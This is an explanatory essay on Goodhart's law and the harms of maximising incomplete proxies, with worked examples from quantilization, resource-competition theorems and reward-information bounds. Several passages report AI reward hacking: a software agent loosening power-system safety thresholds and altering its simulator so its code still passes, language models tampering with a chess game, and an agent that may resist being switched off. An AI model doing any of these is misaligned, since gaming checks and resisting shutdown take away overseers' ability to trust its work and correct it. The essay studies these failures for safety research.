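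*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far U can understate V. Suppose half of ordinary actions turn out a million units better than U indicates, and the other half turn out a million units worse. The average error is zero, so ordinary behaviour looks safe, but the top fraction may consist entirely of actions from the bad half. If errors have no limit in either direction, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. If losses have a limit but gains don't, the best guarantee comes from either maximising U or imitating the base distribution, depending on the numbers.

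Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, the proxy for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and a system trained to maximise it leaned forward and fell over. In another, a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points. The quantilizers, which learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better on the true score than the maximisers in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave quantilizers a guarantee.

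Finally, the bound assumes that the base distribution does not change. A reader of *When to use quantilization* suggested applying the idea to teachers' pay, with a fixed reward for passing a threshold instead of a bonus for every extra mark. Good teachers who care about learning could then pass without drilling their pupils, though weaker teachers would still drill. The reply was that quantilizing instead fits the problem of hiring a teacher at random from those above a threshold. Even there, if all the teachers exploit the measure as far as they can, nothing limits how much of their measured performance is fake.

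## When proxy and target compete for limited resources

A maximiser whose objective doesn't include the target can do as much damage as an adversary if the proxy and the target need the same resource. Suppose an island has 20 hectares of usable land, with x hectares of cropland and y of forest. The islanders value a hectare of forest twice as much as a hectare of crops, so the target is V = x + 2y. Their government measures only cropland, so the proxy is U = x, and forest is an *unmentioned feature*, something the target depends on and the proxy leaves out.

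At the start, x is 2 and y is 10, so V is 22 and 8 hectares lie idle. In past years, cropland varied between 1 and 4 hectares while the forest never changed. Each extra hectare of crops therefore raised V by one, and U and V have a correlation of 1 in the island's records.

Now an agent expands cropland as far as it can, using all the idle land before clearing any forest. V rises to 30 as x reaches 10. Each further hectare of crops replaces a hectare of forest, which lowers V by one. V drops below its starting value once x passes 18, and it ends at 20 when crops cover the whole island.

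An adversary that had to keep 10 hectares of cropland would burn the whole forest at once, reducing V to 10. The table compares the two at several levels of cropland. It also includes someone who fixes the cropland and picks the forest area at random, with every feasible area equally likely.

| Cropland (U) | Average V, forest left to chance | V, indifferent maximiser | V, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
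| 2 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 15 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| 18 | 20 | 22 | 18 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At 10 hectares, the islanders are 20 units better off with an indifferent agent than with a hostile one. At 20 hectares, they are equally well off with either, because only one state of the island has that much cropland.

The result changes if crops and trees don't share land. Suppose crops grow only on a plain of 20 hectares and trees only on a hillside of 10. The same agent plants the whole plain, has no reason to touch the hillside, and ends with V at 40. An adversary with the same cropland still burns the forest and ends with V at 20. So the indifferent agent did harm in the first version only because the crops needed the forest's land.

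Competition isn't always harmful, though. Suppose the islanders in the shared-land example value crops twice as much as forest, so that V = 2x + y. V now starts at 14, reaches 30 when the idle land runs out and 40 when the last tree is gone, which is the most the island can provide. The agent clears as much forest as before, but each hectare of crops is worth more than the forest it replaces. The islanders can't tell from the old records which of these situations they are in, because the forest had never changed and so U and V had a correlation of 1 in both.

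### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of the forest result. They describe the world as a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. A state is feasible if its cost C, a function of all the features, is at most 0. (On the island with shared land, C = x + y − 20.) V and C strictly increase with every feature. U depends on only some of the features and strictly increases with each of those. All three functions are continuous, so small changes in a feature have small effects.

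Their first theorem is that if an agent maximising U settles in a final state, every feature not included in U is at its lowest possible value in that state.

1. Suppose the agent has settled in a state where some unmentioned feature is still above its minimum.
2. Lower that feature slightly. U doesn't change, because it ignores the feature, but the cost falls.
3. Use the room this creates to raise a mentioned feature slightly. The state is still feasible, and U is now higher.
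4. So the original state didn't maximise U, and the agent would not have settled there.

Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the proof never uses the assumption that V increases with the mentioned features. The proof therefore also covers a proxy that people chose only because it used to correlate with the target. If the islanders cared only about forest and the government still measured cropland, the target itself would be the unmentioned feature. The agent would then drive V to its lowest possible value, however closely cropland and forest had correlated in the past.

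Step 2 requires the cost function to increase with every feature. If crops and trees had separate land, the cost function would be the larger of x − 20 and y − 10. Once the crops fill the plain, clearing trees leaves the cost function at 0, so it makes no extra room for crops and the proof fails.

In the forum post *vojtakovarik's shortform*, vojtakovarik objects that both papers rest their headline results on a cost assumption that "almost never holds" and don't make this clear enough. This is a fair criticism of the general claim, since a model in which everything always uses up resources takes trade-offs for granted. But the proof works with a weaker assumption, that close to the highest feasible U, giving up some of the unmentioned feature frees something that a mentioned feature can use. This is plausible for anything that takes up land, money or somebody's time, but much less so for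 something like the honesty of a factory's output reports.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and V is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only A and B in the proxy.

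Suppose the system starts with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7, which uses the whole budget and gives V = 16. Suppose it then raises A and B equally, and lowers C and D equally to stay within the budget.

| A and B | C and D | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

V rises to its highest feasible value and then falls. It drops below its starting value only in the last 1 per cent of the proxy's climb, when U gains 0.14 and V loses 1.86. An agent that stopped at 99 per cent of the highest possible U would have done no net harm. The theorem describes only the state in which a perfect optimiser settles. It doesn't cover how V changes on the way there or how close real optimisers come to that state.

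### How far the target can fall

Reducing a feature to its minimum isn't necessarily disastrous, as the crop-loving islanders show. For their second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for a condition under which maximising any incomplete proxy is bound to be very harmful. The condition is that, for every level v, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and have a V of at least v is *compact*. This means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. In their words, "if you perturb the world too much in any direction" it becomes either infeasible or undesirable.

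They prove that this is equivalent to the following claim. For any incomplete proxy and any level of V, however low, maximising the proxy eventually takes V to that level or below if an unmentioned feature can fall far enough.

Compactness is likely when each feature gets more expensive, or matters less, the more of it there already is. An agent that keeps raising the proxy then has to give up more and more of the unmentioned features for smaller and smaller gains. Neth uses a simple case with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can fall below 0. The target is V = x + y, the proxy is U = x, and a state is feasible if

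2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of happiness takes twice as many resources as the one before. In the best feasible state, x and y are both 3.32 and V = 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness instead of V ends with x = 4.25 and y = 0, so V = 4.25.

Whether this agent does harm depends on where it starts. From x = y = 3, V falls from 6 to 4.25. From x = y = 2, V rises overall, from 4 to 4.25. It first climbs to 6, while the agent can still raise x without lowering y, and then loses most of that gain as x goes from 4 to 4.25 and y falls from 2 to 0.

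Neth concludes that compactness is too weak to explain why maximising a proxy does harm. The condition holds in this example for both starting states, but only one of them leads to a loss. Neth points out that the other avoids a loss because beauty cannot fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −0.26, the agent starting from x = y = 2 would only break even, and if it could fall to −10, V would end at about −5.7. The theorem does require that things can get bad enough for a loss, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell name this as one of their two key criteria. Their result is therefore correct, but applying it to a particular case requires finding out whether things can get that bad.

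Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every target with a lower bound. If V can never be less than 0, all states have a V of at least 0, so the set for v = 0 contains every state that satisfies the cost limit. That set is unbounded, because lowering the features never breaks the limit (compactness ignores the features' own lower bounds). Yet giving V a lower bound need not change which states people prefer. Neth replaces V with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states exactly as before. The agent that starts from x = y = 3 still ends in a worse state, although compactness no longer holds.

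The island also shows that the failure of compactness doesn't make an already chosen proxy safe. If areas could be negative, turning ever more cropland into forest would raise V = x + 2y forever, so compactness would fail. But maximising cropland would still lower V without limit. Compactness would fail because a different proxy, forest, would be harmless, and the theorem is about what happens with every incomplete proxy.

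### Two better conditions

Neth proposes two conditions that each compare particular states.

*Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest V, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum. When it holds, the first theorem implies that an agent that maximises the proxy never reaches a state with the highest V.

*Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned feature starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Given the first theorem, the agent then ends up in a worse state than the one it started in.

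In the example of happiness and beauty, Minimal Balance holds for both starts, because the best state has plenty of beauty. Actual Balance holds only for the start at x = y = 3, because a world without beauty has a V of at most 4.25, which is worse than that start's 6 but better than the other start's 4. Both conditions hold on the original island, and neither holds for the islanders who prefer crops.

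Actual Balance is very close to the conclusion it is used to prove. The theorem establishes that the unmentioned features will be gone, and the condition adds that a world without one of them is worse than the present one. The condition is still useful because people can check it by answering a definite question. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Its members can check the condition without putting a number on the significance of their research. They only need to judge whether any quantity of completely insignificant papers would be better than what they produce now. If no quantity would be, Actual Balance holds.

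Both conditions also require less of V than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others. People who doubt that value can be measured numerically can therefore still use them.

But neither condition is enough unless the theorem's assumption about costs also holds. On the island with separate land for crops and trees, a state with no forest has a V of at most 20, which is below the starting value of 22, so Actual Balance holds. V still rises to 40 because the agent never needs the hillside.

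Neth measures the harm in two ways. The *ideal proxy loss* is the best feasible V minus the V that results from maximising the proxy. The *actual proxy loss* is the starting V minus the V that results from maximising the proxy, so it is negative if V rose. Since nothing in these models changes by itself, the starting V is also what V would be without any optimisation.

| Example | Start | End | Best | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
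|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island, shared land, V = x + 2y | 22 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Island, separate land, V = x + 2y | 22 | 40 | 40 | 0 | −18 |
| Island, shared land, V = 2x + y | 14 | 40 | 40 | 0 | −26 |
| Content recommendation | 16 | 14.14 | 20 | 5.86 | 1.86 |
| Happiness and beauty, from 3 and 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| Happiness and beauty, from 2 and 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

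To choose between using the proxy and doing nothing, people need to know only the actual loss. If they could instead find out what V is and maximise that, the ideal loss is the most they should give up to do so. On the original island, the proxy does only 2 units of harm, but finding a better measure would be worth up to 20.

### Changing the proxy before it fails

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the agent from changing any unmentioned feature. The agent on the original island would then stop when the idle land ran out, with V at 30. Under this rule, every gain in U is also a gain in V. But somebody has to list or detect all the features the agent must leave alone, and these are mostly things that people forgot or couldn't measure. In a world that changes by itself, the agent, like the one in the sushi restaurant, would also have to prevent harmless changes.

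The other remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes, which requires some restriction on the agent. If an agent could lower an unmentioned feature for no reason, it might destroy something valuable while raising U only slightly, and the only safe option would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" agent, which "will not purposelessly decrease" what the proxy leaves out (supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch*, 2020). This is the same as assuming that forest is cleared only when crops need the room, and it excludes adversaries.

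With an efficient agent, the designer can work out which features to mention from their *sensitivity*, which is how much V rises for each unit of the budget spent on a feature:

sensitivity = (change in V per unit of the feature) / (change in cost per unit of the feature).

In the recommendation example, a feature at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start this is 1/2 for revenue and engagement quality and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so attention given to the first two adds seven times as much to V. A proxy that includes only those two is the right choice for now. As they rise, their sensitivity falls. When all four features reach 5, each has a sensitivity of 1/10, and the designer should stop there because V peaks at 20. On the island with V = x + 2y, forest has twice the sensitivity of cropland throughout, so the government should have measured forest from the beginning.

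Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a proxy that includes the features V is most sensitive to raises V, as long as the agent stays close enough to the state where the sensitivities were calculated. The designer must therefore update the proxy often, and the agent must not change the world too fast between updates. They also describe a rule that reaches the best state. In each round, the proxy includes only the most and the least sensitive feature, and the agent holds everything else fixed. The agent moves resources from the least sensitive feature to the most sensitive one, and the rounds continue until all the sensitivities are equal. The proof requires compactness, returns that don't increase and costs that don't flatten out.

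Neth objects that this remedy assumes away the problem. The designer must be able to measure every feature, since any of them may have to enter the proxy at some point. To work out the sensitivities, the designer must also know how V responds to each feature, and a designer who knew that for every state could have the agent maximise V instead. The remedy is therefore more useful as advice to review a measure regularly than as a procedure anyone could follow exactly.

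In a less demanding version, which Neth calls "chill optimization", people need only a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse. They let the agent maximise the best proxy they can think of, stop it when V begins to fall, and look for a better proxy. On the original island they would stop at V = 30, which is 8 above the start but 10 below what was possible. Stopping the agent in time can be difficult, because the damage may appear only after a delay, V may fall for reasons unrelated to the agent, and the agent may resist being switched off. In the recommendation example people would have plenty of warning, because V declines by 4 before any net harm occurs. But if the island had no idle land at the start, V would fall from the first hectare.

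### Pushing on one goal when there is no slack

How soon the losses begin therefore depends on how much room there is to improve the proxy without making anything else worse. John Wentworth (2019) argues in *Constructing Goodhart* that there usually isn't any. His example is the old story of Soviet nail factories that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails because planners judged them by the number they produced. The value of the output depends on the size and strength of the nails as well as their number.

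The number of nails is a good proxy for some decisions. Adding machines affects value only by producing more nails, so a manager who uses the nail count to decide how many machines to buy will choose well. But the shape of the mould affects both the number of nails and their size, so using the count to choose a mould favours nails that are too small.

Even this wouldn't do harm in a factory that had picked its mould at random. The mould would be as likely to be too big as too small, and a factory making uselessly large nails would benefit from shrinking it. But Wentworth expects real factories to have made all the easy improvements already, because everybody agrees to a change that improves one goal and harms no other. Only the trade-offs remain, and the sales and quality departments argue about those. The factory is then at a *Pareto optimum*, where nobody can improve one goal without harming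 another, so an agent that pushes up the number of nails must make something else worse.

The last step is correct by definition, though Wentworth overstates it by saying that all the other goals will suffer, when only one of them has to. For example, a smaller mould might produce more nails that are smaller but just as strong.

A loss in one goal also doesn't have to lower V. Wentworth concedes this, giving the example of a factory so perfectionist that it makes far too few nails. The recommendation system started at a Pareto optimum, with its whole budget in use, and V still rose from 16 to 20 before it fell. At a Pareto optimum, V falls immediately only if the proxy already gets at least as much as it should.

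The premise that real systems have no slack is harder to accept in general. The Indian schools that paid teachers bonuses seem to have had plenty of slack, since results improved even in subjects that earned no bonus. In the breeding experiments, cows selected for milk became less fertile, which fits the premise better. The difference may be that natural selection had acted on reproduction for a very long time, while the schools had not been under comparable pressure.

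Wentworth's reason for the premise is also weakest for the features that matter most here, the ones the proxy leaves out. People miss some improvements in things they can't see, even when those improvements would require no trade-off. A sales department will notice if the factory could make more nails without giving anything up, and a quality department will notice if the nails could be stronger. But a feature is often missing from the proxy because nobody can measure it, and then there may be no department to notice that it could easily be better. Such a system can have slack in the features the proxy leaves out, but that slack doesn't protect them if the agent has no reason to use it for their benefit.

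Another difficulty, raised in the discussion under the post, is that people would have had little reason to choose the proxy if the system had always been at a Pareto optimum. On the island, cropland looks like a good measure because the records come from years with idle land, when U and V had a correlation of 1. In years when crops and forest filled the island, each extra hectare of crops would have lowered V by one, and the correlation would have been −1. So a misleading proxy is most likely where people chose it while resources were spare and kept using it after they were all in use.

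### Mentioning everything with the wrong weights

Putting every feature into the proxy may not be enough, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They study proxies that increase with everything people care about but may weigh the features differently from V. Optimising such a proxy always leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of all Pareto optima, so the agent wastes nothing. But people may like some parts of the frontier much less than others. Cross and colleagues prove that, for any level of V, some proxy of this kind is certain to take V to that level or below if and only if the frontier contains a point where V is that low.

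In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. It can buy better ingredients and serve fewer meals, or buy cheaper ones and serve more. Optimising a proxy that increases with both can still lead the agent to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

On the island, the agent also clears the whole forest if the government measures both crops and forest but swaps their weights, using U = 2x + y when V = x + 2y. V ends at 20, as it does when U ignores the forest.

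The shape of the frontier makes a large difference, however. Suppose an agent optimises the same kind of wrong proxy, 2x + y, where x is happiness, y is beauty and the target is V = x + y, but each unit takes more resources than the last. The agent stops at x = 3.74 and y = 2.74, where V is 6.47, only 0.17 below the best possible value. Ignoring beauty altogether lowers V by 2.40. The agent would give up all beauty only if the weighted sum counted happiness at least 19 times as heavily as beauty. When returns diminish like this, including a feature with a rough weight is much better than leaving it out.

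Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating how likely bad proxies are would require knowing which wrong weights people or training processes tend to choose.

### When scarcity does no harm

Sometimes the proxy and the feature it ignores are complements, as reading lessons and history teaching can be. As a strong case, suppose that crops on the original island need water that only forest can hold. If each hectare of forest holds enough water for one hectare of crops, the agent can grow at most 10 hectares of crops, alongside 10 hectares of forest. V ends at 30, and cutting down more trees would reduce the harvest.

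Even a much weaker link prevents a net loss. If a hectare of forest can supply nine hectares of crops, the agent stops at 18 hectares of crops and 2 of forest, and V returns to its starting value of 22. Any stronger link leaves the islanders better off than they were at the start.

This protection depends on what the agent can do. Many things people value tend to rise and fall together because nobody knows how to get one without the other. An agent that finds a way to irrigate crops without forest removes the link, and V ends at 20 again. A proxy that is safe with one agent can therefore be harmful with a more capable one.

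Scarcity also does no harm to features that use none of the scarce resource. The hillside forest takes up no land that crops could use, so once the plain is full of crops, every amount of forest from 0 to 10 gives the same U. The figure of 40 for V is based on the assumption that the agent leaves alone whatever it doesn't need. If it instead picked one of these tied states at random, V would average 30, which is still above its starting value. An adversary would choose the state where V is 20. But if clearing the hillside freed even a few square metres for crops, the agent would clear it.

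A high lower bound on the unmentioned feature also limits the damage, by capping how much the agent can take from it. If the island's law protects b hectares of forest, V ends at 20 + b, so protecting 2 hectares prevents a net loss and protecting all 10 leaves V at 30. This rule requires less than adding forest to the proxy, because nobody has to decide how many hectares of crops a hectare of forest is worth. But someone must be able to check that the protected amount is still there, which is easy for a forest and hard for something like a community's well-being.

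## What to expect when little is known about the target

The resource theorem can be used only if we know which features a proxy leaves out and what those features use up, and often nobody does. A designer may have only a proxy that has tracked the target in the past and an agent that will push the proxy much further than before. An argument from symmetry suggests that ignorance alone doesn't justify expecting the target to get worse.

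### The symmetry argument

An agent that optimises one quantity can't lower, on average, every unrelated quantity V that lies between 0 and 1. If V is unrelated to what the agent optimises, then so is 1 − V, which rises whenever V falls.

A participant in an online forum gave the example of an agent that makes as many paperclips as possible. If the target V is the ratio of bicycles on the moon to flying horses, there is no reason to expect the agent to lower V rather than raise it. The participant made an exception for targets like the number of happy people, because the world is already arranged to keep that number high and an agent with other aims could disturb the arrangement.

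Both points hold exactly in the grid world that Marklund and colleagues use. A path unrelated to the designer's preferences is worth 0, because the best and worst squares are equally likely to be anywhere. The undisturbed world is worth 7.8, so such a path loses 7.8 even though it isn't aimed at the worst square. Someone with exactly opposite preferences would value the undisturbed world at −7.8 and would gain 7.8 from the same path.

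The symmetry argument therefore covers all possible targets, but the present world already meets people's actual targets fairly well. Marklund and colleagues give three reasons for this. People have improved the world in the past, they are still improving it, and their preferences evolved to fit the world they lived in. For instance, humans evolved to want the amount of oxygen that was already in the air.

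Losing this advantage is still much better than facing an adversary. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the difference with the computer game Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. They imagine a designer who wants a certain city and most dreads one in which every building looks like a giant spider. Filling the world with random blocks would destroy the city but almost certainly not produce any spiders.

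The forum exchange also distinguished between lowering a target and making it harder to raise. Suppose an agent covers the 8 idle hectares of the original island with solar panels. V stays at 22, because the agent leaves the crops and the forest alone. But the highest V the islanders could reach by replanting their land falls from 40 to 24. If they would otherwise have planted trees on the idle land, V would have reached 38, so V is now 16 below the no-agent baseline, though unchanged from the start.

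The symmetry argument doesn't apply to this kind of loss, because an agent that holds all the spare land makes it harder for anyone to raise either V or 1 − V.

### When maximising a flawed proxy is the best policy

In *All I know is Goodhart*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong applies a similar argument to the proxy's error, X = U − V. Suppose the agent knows U but not X, and considers every possible error exactly as likely as its opposite. The errors then cancel on average, so the expected V of any policy equals its U, and the best the agent can do is maximise U.

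In the island example, the proxy U is the amount of cropland, x, and the target V is x + 2y, where y is the amount of forest. Reversing the sign of the error gives the target x − 2y, which islanders might have if they dislike the forest because it harbours malaria. The forest never changed in the past, so the old records fit both targets equally well.

| Cropland (U) | Forest | V if people value forest | V if forest is a nuisance |
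|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 22 | −18 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | −10 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

An agent that gives the two targets equal odds should clear the whole forest, because it risks losing 2 units for a chance of gaining 38.

The last column is an example of what Armstrong calls *The reverse Goodhart problem*. The target rises in step with U at first, then three times as fast once the agent starts to clear forest. For any target V that eventually falls as the proxy U is optimised, there is a mirror-image target, 2U − V, that eventually rises faster than U.

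With symmetric errors, V therefore has at most a 50% chance of ending below its starting value. V falls only if the error X grows by more than U does. The opposite error, −X, is equally likely and would then fall by the same amount, so the mirror target would rise.

Armstrong then supposes the agent also knows that maximising U leaves V lower than doing nothing would. On the island, this rules out the nuisance target, which rises from −18 to 20. The agent can infer that people value forest, and should plant trees on all 20 hectares instead of clearing them. Armstrong also points out that this knowledge rules out more possible errors when the agent is more powerful. If the agent could expand cropland by 98 hectares instead of 18, only an error that grew by more than 98 could leave V lower than before.

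With more than two candidates, the same fact is much less useful. One commenter objected that learning that one policy is harmful reveals little about the others. An agent that knows it shouldn't clear the forest might instead drain a lake for cropland, doing damage nobody had warned it about. Another pointed out that even if the agent knows it has missed exactly one feature, it can't tell when to stop without knowing how much land is idle and how valuable the feature is. Armstrong agreed that this knowledge isn't enough to find a good target, but considered it much better than nothing.

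### What people know about their own values

Several readers thought the mirror target was an unfair example because its definition includes the proxy. If U is a country's GDP and V is human flourishing, the mirror target is twice GDP minus flourishing, which nobody wants. One reader proposed a more careful version of Goodhart's law, in which a correlation seen in ordinary conditions will not hold under strong optimisation unless there is some further reason for it to. The laws of physics provide such a reason for an object's mass to stay correlated with its number of protons and neutrons, but GDP and flourishing have no comparable link.

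Armstrong replied that once GDP is defined, the mirror target is almost as easy to define as flourishing. People who expect flourishing to fall must therefore be relying on something they know about it. He also gave a less contrived example, in which someone wants to maximise total welfare and uses the welfare of the worst-off person as the proxy.

A commenter's comparison with target shooting is a better objection, because it explains why errors might usually point the wrong way. People choose a proxy by trying to aim at V, and they miss slightly. Suppose a rifle's sights are off by one inch, so better ammunition brings shots closer to a point one inch to the right of the bullseye. A shooter whose shots used to land ten inches to the left of the bullseye gains ten inches as they reach it, then loses one as they move past it. Overshooting is normal here, and nobody would have drawn the target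 where the mirror image requires it to be. But the harm is small compared with the gain. The commenter thought disasters happen when people forget a whole dimension, as if they had aimed well but let the bullet fly on forever.

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong tries to identify what people know that makes them fear proxies. He begins with a robot standing between two squares. One possible goal rewards every turn on the left square, and another rewards every turn on the right. The robot thinks the left-hand goal is slightly more probable, so it goes left and stays there forever. A supporter of either goal would have chosen this strategy without knowing which goal the robot would favour, even though it looks reckless. Over 100 turns, committing to one side gives each goal an even chance of 100 points, or 50 on average. Changing sides halfway wastes a turn and gives each goal an average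 of 49.5.

The answer changes if returns diminish. Suppose there are 100 turns and each goal's value is the square root of the turns spent on it. Committing to one side now gives each goal an even chance of 10 or nothing, which averages 5, while changing sides halfway gives both about 7. Armstrong thinks human values are like this, since a world with twice the friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both. An agent that treats such values as linear will go to extremes that people would reject.

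Armstrong also suggests that the agent may not be considering the true goal, or may assign it a low probability because it is complicated. If the true goal is hard to achieve, an uncertain agent may put its effort into easier ones. Armstrong thinks designers would have little reason to fear proxies if they dealt with all these problems. He thinks the hardest part is making sure that the true goal is among the agent's candidates and that the agent doesn't assign it too low a probability.

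### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund and colleagues have also studied, in a separate model, how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before it is safe to maximise. The designer fixes U in advance. The agent understands how the world works and chooses whatever behaviour gives the highest expected U. They compare the resulting V with three other values:

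- the value of an uninformed policy, which is behaviour chosen without any information about what people want;
- the value of maximising an uninformed reward, which is what a competent agent achieves when its goal has nothing to do with what people want;
- the value of minimising the true reward, which is what a competent adversary achieves.

In one example, an agent maintains the software of a power system. If it acts at random, it does little harm, because it is unlikely to produce even one change that its colleagues would accept. A competent agent is more dangerous if it optimises a proxy based on the number of outages and the number of simulation tests passed. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This could cause a catastrophic blackout, even though the agent was not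 trying to cause one.

Marklund and colleagues later stopped using the second value as a reference point because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would happen to do in a particular environment. They replaced it with the unrelated path in the grid world.

They explain their main result with a toy case. Every outcome is either safe (V = 1) or unsafe (V = 0), and a fraction p are safe. The outcomes fall into L groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one of the groups, but the designer doesn't know which. Since the agent picks the outcome with the highest U in the group it can reach, U has to put a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group. To make the final outcome safe with probability s, the designer needs to supply, for each group, an average of at least

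s·log₂(s/p) + (1 − s)·log₂((1 − s)/(1 − p))

bits of information about which outcomes are safe, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Knowing about one group reveals nothing about another, so the designer has to supply L times as much in total.

Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, there are a million groups, and uninformed policies are safe 95 per cent of the time, because most behaviour changes little. The formula then limits what maximising a proxy can achieve.

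| Information in the proxy | Highest possible chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1 million bits | 16.5% |
| 5 million bits | 60% |
| 9.2 million bits | 95% |

Maximising a proxy with a million bits of correct information about what people want is thus much more dangerous than having no proxy at all. The general theorem has the same form, with 1/a in place of L, and the value of maximising an uninformed reward, plus half a standard deviation, in place of p. Here a is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, for the outcome where that average is highest.

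The requirement is modest in the toy case, since 9.2 million bits is a little over a megabyte and learned graders can have billions of parameters. The researchers argue that it is prohibitive in realistic cases. In their model of a coding agent, an outcome is the entire record of what the agent will ever observe. Describing one such record might take terabytes, and each is so unlikely to be attainable that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of them.

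### When one outcome is evidence about another

These enormous numbers depend on the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they are, someone who finds out that one blackout is bad learns nothing about another blackout that differs by a single line in a log file.

The requirement can be far smaller without this assumption. Suppose 100 yes-or-no features describe every outcome, and an outcome is safe only if ten particular features are all present. About one outcome in 1,000 is then safe, as before. But there are only about 17 trillion ways to choose ten features from 100, so 44 bits are enough to identify the ten that matter. A proxy with those 44 bits would be right about every outcome, however many groups there were.

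Human values are not that simple, and the designer and the agent may not share a list of features. The researchers therefore prove a second version of the theorem, in which they sort outcomes into classes. All outcomes in a class have the same reward, but the rewards of different classes are still independent. The result now depends on how often an agent could reach some member of a class, which they argue may be no more often than it could reach a single outcome. They assume that similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances, so if one member of a class is out of reach, all of them are.

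The bound depends largely on that assumption. Suppose instead that each outcome is attainable one time in a million, independently of the others, and that a class contains ten million outcomes. The agent could then reach at least one of them more than 99.99 per cent of the time, and the multiplier in the bound would drop from a million to about 1. Broad classes such as "the power stays on and the software works" probably have some attainable member in most circumstances. The theorem is therefore good evidence that nobody can make a proxy safe by listing good outcomes or patching failures one at a time. It is weaker evidence about proxies learned from examples, which depend on generalising from one outcome to others.

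The model also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the world. The researchers expect that an agent would need much less information at the start if it kept asking people what they want.

### A little pressure on a weak proxy

Optimising a proxy gently can help even when it contains almost no information about the target. In the same model, the agent can start from uninformed policies and multiply each one's probability by a factor proportional to e^(λU), where λ measures the optimisation pressure. As λ rises from zero, the average V initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between U and V among the starting policies, which is again the selection term of the Price equation.

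For any amount of information above zero, the researchers construct a proxy and a level of pressure at which V rises above its uninformed value. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Their proxy adds random noise to a small multiple of the true reward, so its covariance with V is positive whenever some starting policies are better than others.

The five candidates from the comparison of maximisers and adversaries behave similarly. A random pick gives an average V of 5, and U and V have a covariance of 6.2. Average V rises to 5.29 when λ is 0.05 and 6.23 when λ is 0.5, then falls towards 6, the maximiser's average, as λ grows further.

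The theorem shows only that a helpful proxy exists. If U and V have a negative covariance among the starting policies, V falls from the first step. The theorem also doesn't give the designer a way to find the right λ, which depends on the unknown V.

### Is harm the plausible default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* treats harm as the plausible default under strong optimisation pressure, relying on the tail theorems of El-Mhamdi and Hoang and of Majka and El-Mhamdi. It argues that the target V can keep rising only if large errors become rare faster than large values of V do. Nobody can check this condition, because nobody can write down V for a general-purpose AI system. It probably fails, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained.

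The tail theorems don't support this conclusion on their own, because V falls below the pool's average only if the largest errors occur where V is low. The paper's remark about unconstrained dimensions could justify this condition, since the paper also claims that optimisation will trade large losses in those dimensions for small gains in the proxy. But that is the resource argument, which requires the proxy and the neglected features to compete for something.

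People can often judge an outcome they could not have defined, as diners can judge a meal, so the claim that nobody can check whether optimising a proxy serves its target is too strong. But they can't yet examine the extreme outcomes that an agent will reach only under much more optimisation pressure, so checking works best for small increases in that pressure.

As an example of the danger, *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites language models that were told to win at chess and tampered with the game when they judged their opponent too strong to beat. This shows that capable models exploit proxies. But if the target was a fair win, the models would have missed it even without tampering, so the example doesn't show that optimisation lowered V.

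Cross and colleagues prove an even more pessimistic-sounding result, that a disastrous proxy can pass almost any test of accuracy. In one example, an agent sets two switches at a railway junction, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash a 1 is 75 per cent accurate, and maximising it causes the crash.

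However, such a proxy may be unlikely. Suppose we pick one of the four values at random and replace it with a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that maximises the resulting proxy causes a crash only 2.5 per cent of the time. The average V is about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for a random setting.

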